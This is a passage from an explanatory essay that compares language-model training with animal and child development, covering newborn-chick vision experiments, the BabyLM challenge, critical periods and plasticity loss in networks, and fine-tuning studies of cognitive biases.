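The claim that these networks need no more data than a chick is less secure. Pandey and colleagues assume that a brain takes in ten images a second and that a newborn sleeps half the time:

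10 images × 3,600 seconds × 12 hours ≈ 430,000 images a day

On that basis, the 80,000 training images amount to about four hours of a chick's life. But the networks were trained on each image 100 times, and those 8 million presentations would take more than 18 days at the same rate, compared with the chicks' seven days. Whether the networks needed more data than the chicks depends on whether repeated presentations of the same image count.

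The test also helped the networks. The classifier usually trained on labelled pictures of both objects from 11 angles, whereas chicks get no labels. When the researchers trained the classifier on a single angle, scores fell but stayed above chance. They also tried a version without labels, in which a network counted as recognizing an object if it reconstructed the object's image with less error. The convolutional network and three of the four transformers passed.

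### Networks that have to act

All these networks learned from footage that a programmed camera had collected. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead put networks into virtual bodies in the same box and let them move around by themselves for a million time steps. These new networks learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards only for encountering something new.

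Every real chick imprinted, but only 37% of the 312 simulated chicks did. In the harder test with new angles, 87% of the real chicks recognized their object, compared with 5% of the simulated chicks. Another 21% of the simulated chicks went to the unfamiliar object, whose image was closer to what they had seen in training. The simulated chicks also varied far more than the real ones, although they all had the same architecture and learning rules and differed only in their random starting weights and what they happened to see.

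The simulated chicks' reward is a more likely explanation than their vision. They were rewarded for novelty, whereas a real chick approaches what it already knows. Poor vision is probably not the main reason, because similar visual networks had learned to recognize the objects when trained on recorded images. If the reward is the cause, the simulated chicks lacked an inherited drive rather than a better supply of images. Samantha Wood, who works in the same laboratory, argued in a March 2026 talk that animals' abilities come from general-purpose networks coupled with specialized bodies, which is more cautious than saying that experience is enough.

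### Things that experience does not teach a chick

Some neural networks can learn from visual experience that chicks fail to learn from. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* found that chicks raised with a solid-looking virtual object learned to recognize it, but chicks raised with a line drawing did not. *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* repeated the comparison with networks. Transformers that learned from the timing of images also failed on line drawings, while convolutional networks succeeded. The convolutional networks, which have more built-in visual structure, were therefore the worse model of a chick.

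Object permanence, the expectation that things continue to exist when out of sight, poses a more serious difficulty. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised eight chicks in a virtual room where nothing ever went behind anything else. When the chicks' object later disappeared behind one of two screens, all eight searched on the correct side. In a harder version, a screen slid over the object and carried it away, and seven of the eight still went to the right place.

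The researchers then raised four chicks in a world where object permanence was false. Whenever the object went behind one screen, it came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times in four days and never saw the normal event. In the test, they still waited by the screen the object had gone behind, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

A network trained on video of the abnormal world would very probably learn its rule, because the rule was perfectly regular. The chicks did not learn it, or at least did not act on it. Four chicks is a tiny sample, although each completed many trials and all four behaved the same way. A simpler explanation for this second experiment is that a chick goes to the last place it saw its object. That cannot explain the sliding-screen result in the first experiment, so the chicks do seem to have the expectation.

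Experience still has some effect, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop weaker object permanence. Wood and colleagues suspect that the expectation forms before hatching and then becomes difficult to change. Pretraining has no equivalent, because a randomly initialized model has no initial bias strong enough to survive thousands of consistent counterexamples.

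### Experience before birth

An animal can develop traits before hatching that its genes don't directly specify. Long before its eyes open, waves of activity spread across the retina, and the developing brain receives them much as it will later receive images. In *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds* (January 2026), Pandey, Wood and Wood asked what a transformer would learn from these waves alone.

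They generated 160,000 frames of simulated waves, with settings that came from recordings of chick retinas, and trained small transformers on them using the time-based loss. They then looked for three features that neuroscientists find in newborn visual systems:

- **Edges in the early layers.** The researchers showed each network lines at ten different angles. After training, the early layers represented lines at similar angles in similar ways.
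- **Shapes in the later layers.** The test images combined four shapes with four colours. Untrained networks grouped them by colour and trained ones by shape.
- **A widening view.** In the trained networks, the part of the image that affects a unit grew from one layer to the next.

Untrained networks had none of these features. Networks trained on the same frames in scrambled order did not have them either, so the smooth movement of the waves was essential. The shift from colour to shape is perhaps the least surprising result, because the waves carry no information about colour, and tracking it would do little to help a network adapt to them.

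Genes build the retina that produces the waves, and they shape the learning rules that respond to them, so Pandey and colleagues go too far when they conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organizing the visual system. The simulation shows that waves could produce this organization, but not how much of it they produce in a real embryo.

The study does suggest a way around the genomic bottleneck, since a genome may have room for a source of practice images and a rule for learning from them. This practice counts as experience because activity changes connections, and as inheritance because every normal embryo gets much the same waves. It therefore doesn't fit the simple table that puts the genome in one row and early experience in the next. A language model has no such stage, and its first training example comes from the outside world.

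### How many words a child hears

For language, the comparison usually starts with quantity. Estimates from recordings suggest that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year. Olmo 3, whose developers publish their data, trained on 5.93 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word on average, so

5.93 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 4.4 trillion words

| Child | Words heard | Olmo 3's words for each word the child heard |
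|---|---|---|
| Age 4, 2 million a year | 8 million | 560,000 |
| Age 4, 7 million a year | 28 million | 160,000 |
| Age 12, 2 million a year | 24 million | 190,000 |
| Age 12, 7 million a year | 84 million | 53,000 |

A talkative household would need about 600,000 years to produce as much language as Olmo 3 trained on. Some models use even more, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, which trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025. The gap between models' training data and the language children hear was three or four orders of magnitude in 2023, when *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* described the first competition on child-sized text, and is now closer to five.

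Counting words leaves out everything else a child takes in. Yann LeCun has argued that the comparison comes out the other way if one counts bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by LeCun's estimate the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 megabytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth as much. But most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, so the byte count greatly overstates how much there is to learn, as it did for the key-value cache. Neither count measures how much useful information a child gets.

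### Models on a child's ration

Dario Amodei attributes the gap in words between models and children to models starting from random weights. The BabyLM competition partly tests this explanation, because its models also start from random weights but train on about as many words as a child encounters. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the current rules. In the main English track, developers may use at most 100 million words and show the model at most a billion, counting repeats, which allows ten passes. A smaller track allows a tenth of each.

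The standard test of grammar, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with BLiMP's answers about 89% of the time. According to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), the best English score in the 2026 multilingual track was 80.75% in early May. The paper's own model, which was trained on French text, scored 85.97% on a similar test in Quebec French, but the two tests contain different sentences, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

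A randomly initialized network can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as much language as a twelve-year-old has heard. Models presumably use most of the other trillions of words to learn facts, rare skills and languages that no single child learns. Random starting weights may explain some of the gap in data, but they can't explain most of it for grammar.

According to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), models trained on child-sized amounts of data also do not reliably learn in context, so the organizers gave up trying to replace some fine-tuning tests with prompts. The paper cites earlier research in which the attention heads needed for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Children often pick up a new word after hearing it a few times, long before they have heard anywhere near that much language.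 If in-context learning is the counterpart of a child's quick learning, as Jacob Buckman's mapping implies, then a model needs far more text than a child to acquire it. That fits the idea that pretraining has to supply some of what evolution gives a child.

The corpus also resembles a child's experience less in content than in size. Only 29 million of its 100 million words are speech to children. The rest includes film subtitles, books from Project Gutenberg and 15 million words of Simple English Wikipedia. The methods that work best don't resemble child-rearing either. The most popular approach in 2025 was to arrange the text in a helpful order, but the winners mainly changed the architecture or the training procedure. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes the first Chinese edition, in which 18 teams took part. The overall winner used information about how Chinese characters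 are written, whereas Chinese toddlers learn to speak long before they can read.

*The BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a participant's article in The Transmitter, is more positive and reports that some inspiration from how people acquire language does help. Wilcox and other organizers (2025) conclude, correctly it seems, that models can learn robust generalizations about language from as much text as a human gets, but do not yet learn them the way humans do.

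### Through an infant's eyes

Head cameras provide training data closer to what a child sees and hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech recorded from one Australian boy between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of his waking life. The network learned similar representations for video frames and the words that accompanied them, and dissimilar ones for mismatched frames and words.

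The researchers then gave the network a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the boy's surroundings. It chose the correct picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the training data so that words no longer went with the right frames, accuracy fell almost to chance. With pictures of objects the boy had never seen, accuracy was about 35%. So the network had learned connections between words and objects, but they did not extend far beyond what the boy had seen.

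This is good evidence that a child could learn some first nouns by association, but weaker evidence about how children do learn them. The network was trained on a transcript with the words already separated, while an infant hears a continuous stream of sound. The boy's own choices also shaped the video, and the network benefited from them without making any itself. He turned his head towards things that interested him and picked them up, and his parents talked about what he was holding.

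Results are similar for vision alone. In a 2024 study, Orhan and Lake trained networks on 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child. On average, the best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The chicks' task did not require even this much variety. Pandey, Lee and colleagues compared networks trained in the bare white box with networks trained on head-camera footage of adults' daily activities. Some types of network did better with the natural footage and some with the box, but the scores were generally close.

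### Are infants learning a foundation model?

In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) apply the comparison in the other direction, from machines to babies. They address the old question of why human babies can do very little for themselves for many months. The usual explanation is that babies are born too early, with unusually immature brains, because a larger head would not fit through the mother's pelvis.

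The three researchers lined up the stages of brain development in different species and found that human brains are not especially immature at birth. Brain scans also show that infants' networks of connections are much like an adult's. They propose that babies are helpless because they are going through a long period of general learning, as a foundation model does. A foundation model is a large model that spends a long time learning general-purpose representations before anyone uses it for a particular task. It is useless for most of that time, but afterwards it learns new tasks quickly. They suggest that an infant's helpless months similarly lead to faster and more flexible learning later.

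The proposal would explain why infants seem to understand far more than they can do. It also predicts that representations in an infant's brain develop well before the behaviour that will use them, which imaging can test.

But learning general representations does not require helplessness. A chick walks and feeds itself while it learns to recognize objects, and within a week it can recognize them from new angles. Kittens are also born helpless, and nobody explains their helplessness as preparation for abstract thought. The proposal therefore depends on human representations being so much richer that they take longer to learn. This is plausible but hard to separate from the simpler possibility that large brains and weak muscles take a long time to mature. The proposal is also little evidence that infants and models learn from similar data, since two learners can both have a long preparatory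 phase and spend it on entirely different material.

### Acting and getting answers

Animals' own actions affect what they learn, even when they see the same things. In a 1963 experiment, Held and Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movement pulled the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same scene. The walking kittens learned to judge distances, but the passengers failed at tasks such as avoiding a steep drop, at least until they had spent some time moving around freely. A base model is like the passengers in that its predictions during pretraining do not affect which token comes next.

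Infants also learn differently from a person than from a recording. In a study by Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), nine-month-old American babies spent twelve sessions with Mandarin speakers who read to them and played with them. The babies became better at telling Mandarin sounds apart. Other babies got the same material from the same speakers on video or audio, and showed no measurable learning. For a network that trains on sound, a live voice and a good recording would be nearly the same data.

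In 2025, BabyLM's organizers added a track in which models could learn from a responsive teacher. In their example system, a small model read the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, corrected the continuation's grammar and sense, and the small model trained on the correction. Charpentier and colleagues report that scores were generally higher in the ordinary track, where models only read. One of the year's winners did learn through interaction, and one year's entries do not show that conversation is useless to a language model. But the results showed nothing like the difference that a live speaker made to the babies.

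Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, warn against reading too much into similar learning curves, because a model and a child may learn words in the same order through different processes. They recommend changing the training data or its order and checking whether the outcome changes as a theory of child development predicts. The experiments with scrambled retinal waves and with video and mismatched words are examples of such tests.

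### Text as something handed down

Children start with sights, sounds and objects and slowly work out what adults already know, whereas a language model starts with what adults have written down. Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, argue that this makes it a mistake to compare a language model with an individual learner at all. They class language models with writing, printing and libraries, as cultural technologies that pass on what people have found out. Children learn from other people too, but they also find things out by acting on the world and seeing whether it behaves as they expected. Gopnik extended the argument in 2025 with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*.

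The 2023 paper describes an experiment on inventing tools in which people had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round base or an irrelevant object. The ruler is more like a compass, but only the teapot would work. Children between three and seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time in problems like this. Language models at the time were good at identifying which objects usually go together, but less good at choosing the one that would work. Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the argument about where the knowledge comes from does not depend on those scores.

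One reply is that people also get most of their knowledge from others. Dwarkesh Patel made this point to Richard Sutton, using the example of Arctic seal hunting. A ten-year-old who knows that the Earth goes round the Sun was told this and has not checked it. The reply is right about children of that age, and it suggests that pretraining is more like school than infancy. But a child at school can already see, move and understand speech, and uses those abilities to make sense of lessons, while a model starts pretraining without them.

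A model trained on text can also learn things that the text does not state. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists contained no picture of the board, yet the researchers could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The network had learned something about the game that its data only implied, because doing so made the next move easier to predict.

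Reinforcement learning weakens Gopnik's contrast further. A model that writes a program, runs it and gets a score from the result is finding something out by trying it. The term "cultural technology" therefore fits a base model best. However, reinforcement learning usually starts from a base model, so the model's first attempts already draw on methods learned from people.

Treating the text as culture rather than as a childhood gives a better idea of what a base model will learn. The model should do best on subjects people write about at length, and worse on things everyone learns by handling objects but hardly anyone describes, such as how far to tilt a full cup before it spills. Along with facts, it will acquire adults' opinions, fears and ways of speaking, without having had any of the experiences that produced them.

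## Stages and sensitive periods in training

Animals need some experiences early in life to develop normally. If one of a kitten's eyes stays covered for its first few months, the kitten never sees well with that eye, but the same treatment does little harm to an adult cat. Biologists call such a stage a sensitive period, or a critical period if the damage is permanent. Development also happens in order, because an embryo must form some structures before others can grow from them. If pretraining resembles early experience, it may also have stages, and some of them may be the only good time to learn certain things.

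### How to find a stage

The loss usually falls smoothly during training and reveals little about what a network is learning at a given moment, so researchers save checkpoints and compare them. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes the main methods. One is to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity, as Kenneth Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. Success shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A stronger test copies the activity of one component from a run in which the model answers correctly into a run in which it fails. If this restores the correct answer, the component helps cause it.

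The best-known stage is the sudden appearance of induction heads, the attention heads needed for in-context learning, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Kendiukhov summarizes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 transformers, in which in-context learning lowered the loss by less than 0.15 before the change and by about 0.4 afterwards in every model with more than one layer, whatever its size. Like the heads in the Pythia repetition task, induction heads attend to where a sequence appeared before. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records which token came before each token, so the earlier head has to form first, although nobody wrote this order into the training program.

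Hoogland and colleagues looked for stages without deciding in advance what to look for. They tracked a quantity called the local learning coefficient, which estimates how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss at its current level. This quantity rises and falls during training, and they treated its turning points as boundaries between stages. They found five stages in a small transformer with 3 million weights.

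### The rainbow serpent

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same small transformer in more detail. It has two layers of eight attention heads each and trained for 50,000 steps. For every head and every token in a text, they estimated a number called a susceptibility, which shows whether the head helps or hinders the prediction of that token.

To estimate it, they nudge the head's weights at random many times, with a rule that makes nudges that do more damage to the overall loss less likely. They then compare the rise in overall loss with the loss on the chosen token:

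susceptibility = −covariance( rise in overall loss, token's loss − average loss )

Suppose three nudges raise the overall loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the token's loss exceeds the average by 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The average product of the pairs is 0.033 and the product of the two averages is 0.02, so the covariance is 0.013 and the susceptibility is −0.013. Damaging this head raises the loss on this token more than on most, so the head was probably helping to predict it. A positive susceptibility means the head was making the token harder to predict. Wang and colleagues call the negative case expression and the positive case suppression.

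Each token therefore has sixteen numbers, one per head. The researchers calculated them for 260,000 tokens from 13 collections of text, then used a method called UMAP to flatten the sixteen dimensions into a picture that places tokens with similar numbers close together. They coloured the tokens by type, such as word beginnings, word endings, digits and spaces. At the end of training the picture is a long striped shape, which they named the rainbow serpent.

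| Stages | Last checkpoint | What the model learns | What the map looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | Step 900 | Common pairs of tokens | A thin band with the types mixed together |
| LM2 and LM3 | Step 9,000 | Longer patterns, some with gaps; then heads that look at the previous token | Some of the spaces have split off from the band |
| LM4 | Step 17,500 | Induction heads | The band is thicker, with the types in stripes |
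| LM5 | Step 49,900 | Not yet known | The spaces have rejoined the band as a "fin" |

The band is thin because whether the heads on the whole support or oppose a token accounts for almost all the variation (99% at step 900 and 95% at the end of training). It thickens when the induction heads form, because tokens that continue a repeated sequence then separate from the others.

The newly discovered fin consists of space tokens that follow other spaces. The further out a token lies, the more spaces come before it. The model apparently learns to count these spaces, which helps it predict computer code, but nobody has worked out how it does this.

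Wang and colleagues compared four runs with different seeds. In all four, the same types of token ended up in the same parts of the map, and a fin formed. In two of them, the spaces never split off from the band during training. The induction heads also differed between runs. They were the sixth and seventh heads of the second layer (counting from zero) in one run, and head zero in another. The final arrangement was thus more consistent than either the stages leading to it or the roles of individual heads. The researchers examined three of the four runs only briefly, and all four used the same architecture and kind of data.

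### What the anatomy adds

Many of the terms are only labels. The serpent's head and tail are the two ends of the direction in which the sixteen numbers vary most, and its back and belly are the ends of the next direction. UMAP preserves close neighbours but distorts larger distances, so the overall shape means little. Wang and colleagues ignored anything that disappeared when they changed UMAP's settings. Tokens also differ from the cells they are compared to, because cells divide and pass on their state, whereas a token at step 9,000 is the same piece of text as at step 900, measured again. The fin is larger because the tokenizer leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

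The method borrowed from biology is more useful than the names. Biologists expose cells to many conditions, record the activity of thousands of genes, and group the genes that rise and fall together. Wang and colleagues did much the same with attention heads and tokens, and found a structure nobody had been looking for.

Embryologists who know which organ is forming in a given week can also predict what a poison taken that week is likely to damage. The equivalent for a language model would be to disturb training just before the induction heads form and check whether the heads ever recover. Wang and colleagues did not try this, but other researchers had already disturbed the early training of networks that classify images.

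### Networks that started with blurred pictures

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, simulated a childhood cataract in a neural network. A child whose cataract is removed too late may never see well with that eye. They trained a convolutional network to classify small colour photographs, but for the first part of training they blurred every picture by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then switched to sharp pictures for another 160 passes through the data, as many as a network trained without blurring received.

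If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never became as accurate as a normal one, and at worst it made three times as many errors. When the researchers blurred the pictures for only 40 passes and varied when the blurring began, the damage was greatest around pass 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and later blurring did little or no harm. In kittens that had one eye covered for 10 to 12 days, the damage varied with age along a similarly shaped curve. The similarity is loose, because no set number of passes corresponds to a week of a kitten's life.

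Turning the pictures upside down or shuffling the labels left no lasting damage, and replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them. A network trained on noise learns almost nothing about pictures, whereas one trained on blurred pictures learns that pictures have no fine detail. Similarly, rearing animals in the dark can lengthen the critical period and make the effects milder.

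The falling learning rate may explain only part of the impairment. It shrank by 3% with every pass and after 100 passes was about a twentieth of its original value, so sharp pictures that arrived late could hardly change the weights. But the impairment also appeared, over a longer time, when Achille and colleagues kept the learning rate constant. They found a better clue when they measured how strongly the network's output depended on each layer's weights. A normal network relied mostly on its middle layers, while a network trained on blurred pictures for 100 passes relied on its top layers and kept doing so when the pictures became sharp.

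The effect was worse in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found the same for networks with two inputs, like a pair of eyes. These experiments are old and used small networks, but they showed that a critical period can arise without a biological clock.

### A second language for a language model

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start early, although *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) notes that researchers still debate when the critical period ends. Adults also keep their first language when they stop hearing it, whereas young children can lose theirs completely. Some Korean children adopted by French families, even as late as age eight, could not recognize Korean in adulthood.

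One theory attributes both effects to the maturing brain. Another holds that any successful learner becomes harder to change as it learns. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested the second theory on language models, which have no maturing brain. They trained small versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa on 600 million tokens each of English and either German or Finnish. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start. Others completed six passes through the first language before starting the second.

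Models that started English late, as a second language, did as well in it as models that had alternated between the two languages, or slightly better. They also forgot their first language almost entirely once training on it stopped. Both results are the reverse of what happens in people. Training for 48 passes per language instead of six did not reduce this forgetting.

The researchers then built in a critical period. When the second language began, they added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to the first:

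total loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty

With a large λ, the model kept its first language and hardly learned the second, and with a small λ the opposite happened. At values in between, the model roughly reproduced both human effects together.

This is good evidence against the claim that every successful learner must develop a critical period. It is only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate, since a brain differs from GPT-2 in many ways besides having a maturation schedule. The result is compatible with the blurred-picture result, despite the apparent conflict, because German is not a degraded form of English. A network that has learned German already has most of the machinery required for another language, whereas training on blurred pictures never requires a network to represent fine detail.

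### Losing the ability to learn

The models in that study were trained on little text by current standards. After much longer training, a network may become slower to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. Training on other languages at first helped most models learn Vietnamese, but eventually it began to hinder them. A model with 5 million weights got worse at learning Vietnamese from the first cycle on, and one with 83 million got worse after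 the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, improved by more than 1.5% before it also began to decline.

They fitted a formula to these turning points, in which *P* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline starts:

*T* = 0.000013 × *P*^0.8269

For a billion weights, *T* is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 8 billion weights, the formula gives roughly 10 trillion tokens, less than the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. For 70 billion, it gives about 60 trillion, four times the amount used to train Llama 3 70B. These are long extrapolations from small models, and two of the eight models fit the formula poorly. The decline is also small, so a model past its turning point can still learn a language.

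Models can also lose plasticity without changing languages. Three of the smaller ones did when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, which is closer to ordinary pretraining.

The cause is unclear. Researchers have often blamed growing weights, but in the model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank for twelve cycles while the model's ability to learn was falling. In another model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But among the models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined closely, the one with the worst losses had no such trend. They found no single measurement that tracked the decline in every model.

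### Pretraining for too long

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights that other developers had trained on 3 trillion tokens and released with checkpoints from during training. The base model improved steadily to the end. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on the instruction test than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. It did no better than a version with half as much pretraining. A 7-billion-weight model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, which is consistent with the formula from the language rotation, though the two studies measured different things.

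To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models at different points in pretraining. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Imagine a network with two layers and no curved functions, which learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. With noise of size γ and layers *d* units wide, learning one more feature of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by about

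(2*d*γ² − σ) × σ

Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ², but noise can then disturb that feature, which adds 2*d*γ²σ to the loss. If 2*d*γ² is 2, a feature of strength 5 lowers the loss by 15, while a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1. Because the network learns strong features first, past some point further pretraining makes the disturbed network worse.

Fine-tuning is more purposeful than adding noise, but it produced the same pattern in experiments with small models. A lower learning rate reduces the damage, although the model may then learn the new task less well.

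Overtraining a network has nearly the opposite effect to the end of a critical period in a brain. After a critical period, the brain resists change, which makes new learning harder but protects earlier learning. An overtrained network still changes as readily as before, but loses more of what it had learned when it does.

Developers can influence how adaptable a model will be. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. Models trained with more weight decay gained more from fine-tuning, and some that were worse as base models were better after fine-tuning.

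### The same data, early or late

To test directly for a sensitive period, researchers can give a network the same data at different points in training and compare the results. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) did this with data that contain no language. Each example lists items being added to the top of a pile or taken off it, and the model has to state what is left. The researchers inserted a phase of training on these examples, about 1% as long as pretraining, at the start, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, or at the end.

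They then fine-tuned the 135-million-weight models to answer questions that take several steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. The phase helped most when it came at the start, less in the middle, and not at all at the end. The largest gain from early exposure was 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and some advantage remained after billions of tokens of ordinary text. The early phase did not make the models noticeably better at predicting text, so its benefit could not be seen from the loss alone.

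The content of the phase mattered as well as its timing. A version in which items leave in the order they arrived gave no benefit. In a separate test on an artificial puzzle, shuffling the trained weights within each part of the network removed most of the gain, so most of it depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on their sizes.

This is the clearest sensitive period found in a language model so far, though only in small models and with one kind of data. Engineers can evidently give a model something like the waves of activity that cross a chick's retina before hatching, and this works best before the model sees any real text. The parallel with children does not extend to a late start in language. Deaf children who have had no other language and encounter sign language late never become fully fluent, whereas the models did better when they began without language. Similarly,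 Constantinescu and colleagues found that starting with Java, a programming language, helped a model's English grammar more than starting with most human languages did.

*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (Harwani and Zheng, 2026) reports that early data can also do harm. Harwani and Zheng trained models with 100 million to a billion weights, each on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training. In the second half, every model got three parts English to one part of the other material. At every size, models that had not started with English finished with a higher loss on English than those that had.

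Harwani and Zheng attribute this to the early data having already taken up capacity. But the English-first models did 87.5% of their training in English, compared with 37.5% for the others, so the gap may reflect the amount of English as well as its timing. When Constantinescu and colleagues kept the amounts equal, starting late did no harm. Harwani and Zheng's experiments on simple image networks give better evidence of a lasting effect. The second phase of training was four times as long as the first, yet small networks that had started with randomly labelled pictures stayed worse, while large ones recovered almost completely.

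Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, kept the amount of specialist data fixed. Their models trained on a set of texts about music exactly once, with some mixed into pretraining and the rest saved for a separate stage afterwards. The more of the music data they moved into pretraining, the worse the models did on music at the end of the second stage. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on chemistry. After this, the models that had trained on some of the music data during pretraining retained more of it, and splitting the data between the two stages gave the best results. Early and late exposure therefore have different effects even when the total amount of data is the same, and testing only before the chemistry fine-tuning would have favoured the wrong schedule.

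### What closes a window

Sensitive periods in the brain end partly because of regulated biological programs. Achille and colleagues cite research that attributes critical periods to chemical signals that control how easily connections change. Constantinescu and colleagues list other possible causes, such as the removal of little-used connections, which peaks in late childhood and adolescence, and the growth of insulation around nerve fibres. Experience also affects these processes, as the animals reared in the dark show, but genes help set their timing.

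A standard language model has no such program. The closest equivalent is the learning-rate schedule, which developers choose and can restart at any time. The rest depends on how training has gone so far: which layers the network relies on, which units have become inactive, and how many fragile features have accumulated. Growing weights may contribute, but they do not explain the decline on their own.

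The timing of sensitive periods therefore depends on different things in animals and networks. A kitten grows older whether or not it sees anything, so it can lose the sight in an eye if visual experience comes too late. A network's checkpoint can be stored for ten years and then resume training exactly where it stopped. Predicting whether a network will still learn from new data requires knowing what it has trained on, for how many steps and at what learning rate, but not its age.

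## How far fine-tuning changes what pretraining established

A small amount of fine-tuning can have a large effect if all of it pushes the model in the same direction. However, the fine-tuning data for the Olmo 3 family came to less than a hundredth of the pretraining text, so it is plausible that pretraining settles a model's habits and fine-tuning changes little beneath the surface. Many people think of human development this way, with early experience giving a person a basic disposition that later experience only adjusts.

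### Swapping the instruction data

Psychologists use adoption to separate the influence of a child's birth parents from that of the home. If adopted children resemble their birth parents in some trait more than the people who raised them, the home probably shaped that trait less than genes or events before the adoption did. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) makes a similar comparison for cognitive biases in language models. Such biases are systematic errors of judgment, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate.

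Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets (collections of requests with good answers), Tulu-2 and Flan. They call this procedure cross-tuning. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced twelve models. The base models' developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan.

They tested the models for 32 biases, using pairs of questions. Anchoring, for example, is the undue influence of an arbitrary number on a judgment. One question asks what share of a company's testing equipment to assign to a new procedure, and the other asks the same thing after first asking whether to assign more than 74%. A model that assigns more after seeing 74% gets a positive score. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no consistent difference. The table gives the averages over three seeds for four of the biases.

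| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (swayed by wording) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias (judging a valid argument by its conclusion) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Information bias (seeking facts that cannot affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

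Framing and belief bias depend on the base model and hardly at all on the fine-tuning dataset. Information bias appears only when T5 is fine-tuned on Flan, so neither the base model nor the dataset alone accounts for it.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in a space with 32 dimensions. They then asked whether the points formed clearer groups by base model or by dataset. Their main measure, the silhouette score, is the average over all models of

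(*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

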